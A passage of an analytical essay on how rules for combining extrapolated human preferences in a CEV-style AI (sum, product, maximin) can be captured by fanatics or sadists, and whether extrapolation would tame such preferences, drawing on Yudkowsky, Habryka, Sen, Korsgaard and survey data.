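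Suppose a million people sincerely believe that a painful cure would be good for Steve. Steve disagrees and, by his own account, would lose 500t. If each of the million gains 0.001t, the numbers are the same as in the spectator example. But because these people care about Steve's well-being, Cederborg's rule counts their preferences without requiring his consent, and the sum rule selects the full cure. The weight filter may not help either, because these people would gladly give Steve a painkiller.

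We could close this gap by always requiring Steve's approval. The AI would then have to ignore other people's concern for an infant, or for someone too depressed to want help, unless it could work out what the infant or depressed person would approve of in a better state. The two-round method handles Steve's case well, because the people who want to cure him can do so only if he is no worse off by his own standards.

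**Accepted harm.** Suppose Steve, a repentant criminal, approves of the AI counting the public's wish to punish him, perhaps with a mild punishment in mind. If a million people share that wish and the numbers are the same as in the spectator example, the sum rule selects the maximum punishment. Steve approved of counting the preference, not of this result, so he would need to approve of counting it only up to a limit. The AI would also need to disregard any approval he gave to escape a threat.

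### When everyone agrees

Laundering can override a preference that everybody shares. Suppose Ann and Bob hate each other so much that each counts the other's comfort at −2 and their own at 1. Each then has a utility of 1 − 2 = −1 if both are comfortable and 0 if both are ruined, so they both prefer ruin. An AI using the weight filter would make them both comfortable anyway. This violates Strong Pareto, one of the conditions from which Harsanyi derived the sum. He could apply his theorem to laundered preferences instead, but it would then no longer guarantee people what they unanimously want.

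Most of us would probably side with the AI in this case. In 1970, Amartya Sen described a less hostile case that is harder to decide. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

If each man may decide whether he reads the book, then nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. These rankings form a cycle, so even this small amount of personal freedom can conflict with unanimity. Economists call this the liberal paradox.

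Laundering removes the cycle by ignoring what each man wants the other to read. Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. The two-round method gives a different answer. Suppose each man has his own copy. Lewd gains 1 from reading and 2 if Prude reads, while Prude loses 1 from reading and 2 if Lewd reads. In the first round, only Lewd reads, so Lewd gets 1 and Prude gets −2. If only Prude reads, Lewd gets 2 and Prude gets −1, so each is better off by 1 than in the first round. The product rule selects this outcome in the second round.

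The method starts by ignoring meddlesome preferences and ends with Prude reading a book he hates. That is odd, but neither man is worse off than if he had been left alone, and each gets something he wants more. Anyone who thinks people should be free to make such bargains has little reason to object. The same reasoning would let Ann and Bob ruin each other, which is harder to accept.

Sen later suggested another way out. Someone can prefer an outcome without wanting that preference to count, perhaps because they think the outcome is none of their business. Yudkowsky builds a similar test into CEV. Before working out Fred's volition, the AI would ask whether Fred wants a given desire included in it. Prude might decide that his feelings about Lewd's reading shouldn't count, but the test wouldn't remove the sadistic desires of someone who is content to be a sadist.

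### Who decides what is anti-social

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered biasing CEV toward kindness by extrapolating people's compassion without their hatred, and rejected it. He argued that the judgment that compassion is good and hatred is bad would have to come from a human mind, and CEV already extrapolates people's wish to be better than they are. He preferred to use everyone's ability to make such judgments rather than one programmer's guess about the answer. He also argued that changing the procedure would add complexity and chances for error, and might rule out something that made more sense than the programmer realized.

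He gives the same answer to people who want the AI to start with a bill of rights. If he wrote down ten rights, he expects he would get at least three wrong. He also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building an AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. We should follow the same advice we would give them. We would not tell them to remove the preferences they consider anti-social, because they might start with the wish to leave their religion.

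Yudkowsky allows programmers to refuse to run an AI whose results they can't accept. They could then try another starting point, such as an imaginary civilization of people in the "99% niceness bracket". But he would limit them to about three attempts, because someone who looks through sixteen designs for one they like is choosing the outcome themselves. By that standard, trying all four of the methods above and keeping the one with the nicest results would already be too much.

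This objection is strongest if most people would keep their hatred after reflection, because the designer would then be replacing humanity's judgment with their own, however good their reasons. It is much weaker against a filter aimed at the sadists in the moral parliament. The lottery gives these sadists power even though few people agree with them, and nearly everyone else would want to exclude their wish to cause harm. Leaving that wish in is also a decision by the designer, and it is much worse for everyone else.

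Arguments are unlikely to persuade the sadists themselves. Harsanyi concedes that reasoning can show only what people should do if they already want to serve common human interests. Delegates representing everyone's extrapolated preferences could vote on the filter instead, but they would need a rule for combining their votes. If that rule made a lottery the default if they disagreed, the sadists' delegates could demand concessions before agreeing to any filter. Before the vote, the designers would have to choose a rule that doesn't reward such threats.

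## Whether extrapolation creates or tames such agents

So far, the fanatic and the spectators have kept the same preferences. An AI following CEV would extrapolate people's preferences before combining them, and if people lost their hatred and fanaticism in the process, the choice of rule might not matter much. Yudkowsky hoped for something like this. But extrapolation that removes one person's grudge could make another more single-minded, so the effect of each clause of CEV depends on whose preferences the AI extrapolates.

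### Knowing more and thinking longer

Some hatred rests on a mistake. If Fred wants Steve punished for a theft someone else committed, he will probably drop the wish once he knows the truth. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes how Hitler, given perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology, might realize that the Jews hadn't caused the things he blamed on them and give up his anti-Semitism in embarrassment. Longer thought can also weaken a wish to harm others. In Arbital's example, someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might abandon that wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.

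Fanatics may refuse to have that discussion. *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* describes a traditional account of fanaticism, drawn from Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant. On this account, fanatics never waver in their commitment to an ideal, won't expose it to rational criticism, and believe it rests on some authority other than reason.

An AI can extrapolate people's preferences without simulating an argument with them. In the comments on *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a reply apparently written by Yudkowsky contrasts two ways of adding knowledge. The AI could imagine telling a Christian fundamentalist that God doesn't exist, and model them screaming back. Or it could work out what the fundamentalist would choose if they shared the AI's predictions about the results of each action. The reply favors the second method, which doesn't depend on a fanatic's willingness to listen.

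Stubbornness can also reduce a person's influence. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be indignant if he found box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this question "muddled", and muddled opposition counts for less in CEV. This doesn't apply to a fanatic who would never feel let down, whatever the facts were.

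New facts can remove a wish only if the wish depends on a belief. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, expects that very few people would choose to go on believing falsehoods that matter for the future. One commenter replied that a religious zealot might at first want sinners in hell because God wants it, but come to see their suffering as part of what makes a world just. The zealot could then lose his faith and still want a hell. Bob, who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, may also have no false belief to correct. The spectators already know that the victim is suffering, and they enjoy the suffering itself.

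Longer thought could create new extreme preferences, because people may follow their principles further than they do now. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* calls some possible results "CEV-insane". One example is a Buddhist who concludes that life is suffering and that the solution is to end all life. Even without hating anyone, this person could veto everyone else's survival if the product rule used the empty world as its baseline.

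### Becoming the people we wish we were

The third clause, "were more the people we wished we were", saves Steve because Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Fred imagines becoming a celestial being of pure energy, and his hope of hating nobody would grow stronger over the years even after he stopped believing in such beings. Yudkowsky calls Fred's change of heart a medium-distance extrapolation, meaning that the present Fred would need a lot of education and argument before he agreed with it.

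The result depends on what Fred admires. Suppose instead that he considers it his duty to hate Steve, is ashamed of the pity he sometimes feels, and hopes to become someone who never feels it. The same procedure would then reduce his pity and make him more determined to kill Steve.

Suppose that, among the ten people in the first example, the fanatic would value victory at 20 if he thought only of his cause, but his horror at what it would do to the nine others reduces that value by 15, so his M is 5. Under the sum rule he gets nothing, because M is below 9. If he sees his horror as weakness and extrapolation removes it, M rises to 20 and he gets everything. If he would rather be rid of his devotion and extrapolation removes that instead, he sides with the nine. Under the product rule he gets a tenth whether M is 5 or 20. Under maximin his share falls from about 17 percent to about 5 percent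 as M rises from 5 to 20.

Arbital includes greater self-control among the changes extrapolation makes, but notes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control which other parts. In its example, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes their motives are good. A printout of their emotions would show them a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind. They would do so because they disapprove of bitterness, whereas a zealot who saw a similar printout might be proud of the bitterness.

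Even people who sincerely want to be more moral may not want to question their values. Someone who asks for help becoming a better person may partly be asking for fewer doubts about what they already believe.

*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that this clause will drive people apart. A fundamentalist Christian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian might all be equally kind to their neighbors. They differ more in how they vote, and most of all in how they would redesign the universe. People's ideas about who they should become are closer to their ideas for redesigning the universe, and nearly everyone's paradise would be hell for the others. The post suggests finding out what people have in common before extrapolating.

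The reply's author, apparently Yudkowsky, says that extrapolation would mostly eliminate this kind of abstract thinking, except where it applied to "particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios". A Marxist, for example, would have to consider what living in the planned society would be like. This might tame many grand ideals, since few of them describe daily life. But he also says that he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly when he designed CEV, and that he is still unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against their urges.

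The order of the changes may matter too. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* next supposes that Hitler gains control over his own mind before he gains the knowledge. He might then fix his values in place, for fear that learning more would make him less of a Nazi. One commenter objected that it never makes sense to turn something we want only as a means into something we want for its own sake. If Hitler hated the Jews only because he thought they caused harm, he would have no reason to preserve his hatred. Another pointed out that CEV is supposed to consider many possible extrapolations of each person, and to treat disagreement between them as uncertainty about what that person wants. This prevents an arbitrary choice of order from determining the result, but the commenter admits that it leaves open how much weight each extrapolation should get.

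### Growing up together

Yudkowsky added the fourth clause, "had grown up farther together", partly to include the social forces that make people kinder. A fanatic who spent years among the nine others might come to like them, and a spectator who got to know the victim might no longer enjoy watching.

But people also learn hatred from each other. Fanatics often identify with a group that shares their cause, and feel threatened as long as other people reject their values. More contact with unbelievers could make this worse. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* says the clause only obscures how hard it is to bring people's ideals together, and one commenter adds that social pressure makes people's behavior converge much faster than their values. An extrapolated fanatic might therefore behave more politely but still want the whole future for his cause.

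Under Yudkowsky's rules about distance, an extrapolated wish has less power to make something happen the harder it is to explain to the present person, though it keeps much of its power to prevent things. A kinder future Fred could therefore stop the present Fred from killing Steve, while a more alien and fanatical future Fred would have difficulty getting the AI to do anything for him. This gives some protection against fanaticism that extrapolation creates, but none against present-day fanatics whose wishes never change, because their extrapolated wishes are no harder to explain to them.

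### Larger appetites

Most people's wishes seem modest because they have never had to decide what to do with a galaxy. Under extrapolation, they would learn that they could have one. In the comments on his post, Habryka argues that the vast majority of people seem to want children, and want their children to have children, which alone would eventually fill the cosmos. He means this as reassurance that the future wouldn't be empty, but it also suggests that people who look easy to satisfy may have wishes that could use any amount of resources.

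Suppose Ann wants as many planets as possible to be wildlife reserves, and believes that Earth is the only planet available. Nine other people want to go on living on Earth. On the AI's common scale, each reserve is worth 1 to Ann, and staying on Earth is worth 1 to each of the others. When Ann learns that a million other planets are within reach, her possible gain becomes a million times larger, although her values haven't changed.

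At first, this makes the conflict easier to resolve. Under the sum rule, the nine keep Earth, which is worth 9 to them and 1 to Ann, and she gets the rest. But if the AI can get more planets by putting Earth at risk, the sum rule would require sacrificing Earth for any project that gave Ann more than nine additional planets.

The product rule has a different problem if extrapolation enlarges only some people's appetites. In the earlier example with ten people, the nine who were easily satisfied (with an a of 0.1) each got about 5.3 percent of the resources, and the one linear agent got the rest. If extrapolation makes four of the nine linear too, the five linear agents get 18.2 percent each. The five who are still easily satisfied get 1.8 percent each, which gives them about 16 percent less utility than an equal division would. If everyone becomes linear, each person gets a tenth.

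Learning about cosmic resources doesn't make people malicious, and sharing a galaxy is easier than sharing a planet. But that knowledge does make linear and unbounded preferences more likely than we would guess from how people live now.

### When most people are not nice

In 2004 Yudkowsky answered people who thought the rest of humanity was too wicked for CEV. He wrote that they were imagining a terrible future and saying "Yuck", but the AI would extrapolate the part of them that said "Yuck", not the part that imagined the future. If we think people are rotten, we must be comparing them with something better, and the idea of something better also comes from a human mind.

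This is a good reply to the worry that CEV would give people a future they would hate, but it is less helpful when people react differently to the same future. The spectators don't say "Yuck" when they see the victim suffer, and a fanatic might say it about the future the nine others want.

Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but he called his own reasoning "worthless" because it was only an impression. He supposed that just 20 percent of people are nice, or would become nice after extrapolation. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80 percent from voting themselves into hell. But they might let anyone with enough computing power use it however they liked, including to create innocent minds and torture them. They might also exclude the nice 20 percent from the process, or make sure those people grew up to be selfish too. Yudkowsky considered this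 outcome "a real possibility" under CEV.

In Arbital's later version, the "selfish bastards" problem, a 90 percent majority would be happy to let people own artificial minds as slaves, as long as they could be owners themselves. By stipulation, any reasonable extrapolation method would give this result, so it isn't due to a badly designed one.

We can represent this case with the first example by making the nine others selfish and replacing the fanatic with someone who objects to slavery. The sum rule then prevents slavery if the objector's M is above 9. The feature that lets a fanatic take everything from nine innocent people would also let one decent person stop nine slaveowners. Arbital rules this out by stipulating that the majority would enjoy their power enough to outweigh even a strong minority. Under the product rule, the objector prevents slavery only a tenth of the time, however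 much it matters to them. None of the rules gives any weight to the slaves, since CEV extrapolates only people who already exist.

Arbital's answer is the fallback described in the previous section, which drops people who would ignore everyone else if they had the power. In 2004 Yudkowsky relied on a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the result and either approve it or shut the AI down. He worried about this safeguard too, because a good future would probably contain something that horrifies us. Someone from the America of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage, and even an abolitionist might wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea. The judge would have to distinguish moral progress from moral disaster when both might look disgusting.

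### Coherent cruelty

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone could be fully informed, perfectly consistent and still cruel. Christine Korsgaard, in the Kantian tradition, argued that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in themselves and in others. If she is right, a cruel person is making a mistake, and enough reflection should reveal it.

Allan Gibbard replied in 1999 by imagining an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer and has no false beliefs or conflicting aims. Sharon Street discussed him and similar characters, whom she called "ideally coherent eccentrics", in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks that what someone has reason to do depends on what they already value, so she accepts that such a Caligula would have reason to torture people. But she thinks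 he would be very unlike the people we know.

If a coherent Caligula is possible, CEV can't rely on knowledge and consistency alone to remove cruelty. But real people have conflicting wishes, and most cruel people also love someone, want to be admired and feel some shame. Whether extrapolation would tame them depends on which of these motives prevailed, which we can't determine by logic.

It is also unclear how full information would change a person. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know at first hand what all their possible lives would be like. Some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives, so a person who had already lived many others could no longer experience them in the same way. A comment on Arbital's entry recounts another of his objections, that an idealized self might find the original person's life so inferior that it recommended death. The commenter proposes giving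 the idealized self only the knowledge and skills that the original could acquire with enough time, so that it would see the original as misinformed rather than hopeless. Without a limit like this, extrapolation might create people who preferred the empty world.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what people can appreciate depends on their character, so making someone fully informed may require turning them into a different kind of person, whose preferences need not have any authority over the original person's.

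Suppose we want Fred to know about Steve's pain. If he learns only how intense it is, he may be delighted. If he has to feel it as Steve does, including Steve's desperate wish for it to stop, he may well stop wanting to hurt him. But then we have given Fred some of Steve's motives as well as facts. It is hard to say whether this counts as "knowing more", and the answer could determine whether Fred remains a sadist.

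Joe Carlsmith's *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) argues more generally that many reasonable ways to idealize a person can lead to different results, and that nothing about the person's present attitudes need single out one of them as correct. At some point, people have to decide what to value instead of discovering what an ideal version of them would value. For CEV, this means the designers' choice of method could determine whether the same person is extrapolated into a saint or a fanatic.

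### Whether a dictator would become kind

The recent debate began when Habryka asked what Vladimir Putin would do with the world if he had everything he wanted, no longer needed to protect his position, and could make himself wiser. Habryka thinks the result would probably be good, or at least much better than a nearly empty future or one shaped by a non-human mind.

Habryka mainly argues that dictators do most of their evil to stay in power. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whatever he would prefer. If nothing threatened his power, he would no longer have that reason to be cruel. Habryka adds that dictators also have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty, and that nations tend to exaggerate how evil their enemies' leaders are.

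Several commenters replied that some people enjoy power over others for its own sake. One argued that Stalin and the Kim dynasty became more brutal once nobody could check them, the opposite of what we would expect from Habryka's argument. The same commenter described a self-reinforcing hatred, in which someone who hates Bob tortures him as much as possible, is furious that he isn't suffering more, and makes copies of him to torture. Habryka answered that this sounds like a compulsion people would want to lose once they reflected on it. The commenter replied that such a person might foresee that reflection would lead them to spare Bob, and so reflect only in ways that kept the hatred intact.

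Another commenter suggested that most sadists want the feeling of power rather than power itself, and would stop hurting people if it made them feel awful. If so, an AI could give them the feeling without a victim. Habryka was skeptical, since we could redescribe almost any wish as a wish for the feeling of having it fulfilled.

A dictator also might not reflect much at all. One commenter, who credits a similar point to Wei Dai, doubts that most people have any interest in examining their values. They might use an AI to become healthier and cleverer without ever asking whether what they want is good. CEV wouldn't need them to be interested, because the AI would do the extrapolating, but the AI would have to predict the result of a process they might never go through on their own.

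Habryka's standard for a good result is also lower than the one we need here. He accepts that a dictator might keep an enemy on Earth and torture him forever, but would still count that future as good overall because the rest of the universe would flourish. That enemy is in the same position as the victim in the second example. Even on this optimistic view, some people would still want to hurt particular individuals.

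*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), part of Forethought's research on moral progress, is less optimistic that future decision-makers will come to share the right values. If there are objective moral truths, they may be too alien to motivate people. If there are none, people who start with different values are unlikely to end up with the same highly specific ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in partial agreement combined with trade, but warn that threats to destroy value could undo the gains. Extrapolation might therefore leave most of the bargaining problems it was supposed to reduce.

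### How common such wishes are

Nobody has extrapolated a person's preferences, so these numbers are guesses. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* estimates that between 5 and 50 percent of people are "CEV-monsters", who would still value other people's suffering when they had nothing to fear. One commenter thought that about 1 percent of people, and perhaps 10 percent of those who gain power, have more sadism than empathy once they are free of pressure. Another thought that fewer than 5 percent would want large-scale suffering after reflection, but found it more believable that 5 percent or more would want revenge on particular enemies. Habryka puts the chance that Putin has an active taste for torture at about 3 percent.

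We know something about people's present wishes from a survey of 1,084 people reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. The survey included a question on whether humanity should build a hell, if none exists, where the wicked would suffer terribly forever. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. Requiring all three answers makes it less likely that these people had misread a question. But their answers had no consequences, and many of them might recoil from a real hell.

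There is some evidence that people's hostility can weaken when they think about it. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published a field experiment in which 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters in Miami. Some voters had a conversation of about ten minutes in which the canvasser encouraged them to think about transgender people's experiences by recalling a time when others had judged them for being different. The rest talked about recycling. The first group became less prejudiced against transgender people, and the difference remained three months later.

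That is a large effect for ten minutes, and extrapolation could provide the equivalent of years. But the experiment measured average attitudes among people willing to talk to a stranger at the door, most of whom were presumably not fanatics. We can infer little from an improvement in the average about the most hostile people, and under some rules a few of them are enough to cause a disaster.

*David Althaus's Shortform* names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as two traits that may survive even long reflection. Althaus finds it plausible that some fanatics with access to advanced AI would regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and would instead change reality to fit those beliefs.

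### How many can remain

The table shows how many people in a population of eight billion could keep such preferences before they did the damage described, assuming that extrapolation leaves everyone else with ordinary stakes.

| Rule | Who remains | Damage | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Fanatics with one cause and an M of 1,000 | They take the whole future | About 8 million |
| Sum | Fanatics with one cause and an M of a million | They take the whole future | About 8,000 |
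| Sum | Spectators who enjoy one victim's suffering | Maximum harm to the victim | Just over 500,000 |
| Product, baseline of 0 | Fanatics with one cause | They take half the future | 4 billion |
| Product, lottery baseline | Spoilants, with Hell a million times as bad as Heaven is good | Everyone else does no better than nothing | About 8,000 |
| Maximin | An agent with an M of 0.001 | It takes 99.9 percent of the future | 1 |
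| Maximin | A spoilant | Everyone else does no better than nothing | 1 |

Under the sum rule, taming most people may not be enough. If all eight billion people started out as spectators, extrapolation would have to change the minds of about 99.994 percent of them to protect a single victim. Alternatively, it could leave everyone slightly sadistic if it made their enjoyment 16,000 times weaker. Intense fanatics are easier to tame in one respect, because halving their intensity doubles the number needed to outweigh a victim.

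The product rule with a baseline of 0 is the least affected by fanatics who remain after extrapolation, since each gets only one person's share. The product rule with the lottery baseline is much more vulnerable to them. If 12 percent of people wanted a hell for everyone else, similar to the proportion in the survey who wanted one for evil people, the others would give up everything to avoid the lottery once Hell was about seven times as bad as Heaven is good. If extrapolation changed the minds of 99 percent of these people, Hell would have to be about 830 times as bad as Heaven is good. That is a big improvement, but an AI might well be able to create a Hell worse than that.

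Maximin needs extrapolation to work on every person. So does a rule that allows only changes nobody objects to, and so does a sum of utilities scaled to equal variance if one person wants a single exact design for the AI's successor. Under these rules, extrapolation could also do harm by creating one extreme agent where there was none, even if it made everyone else kinder.
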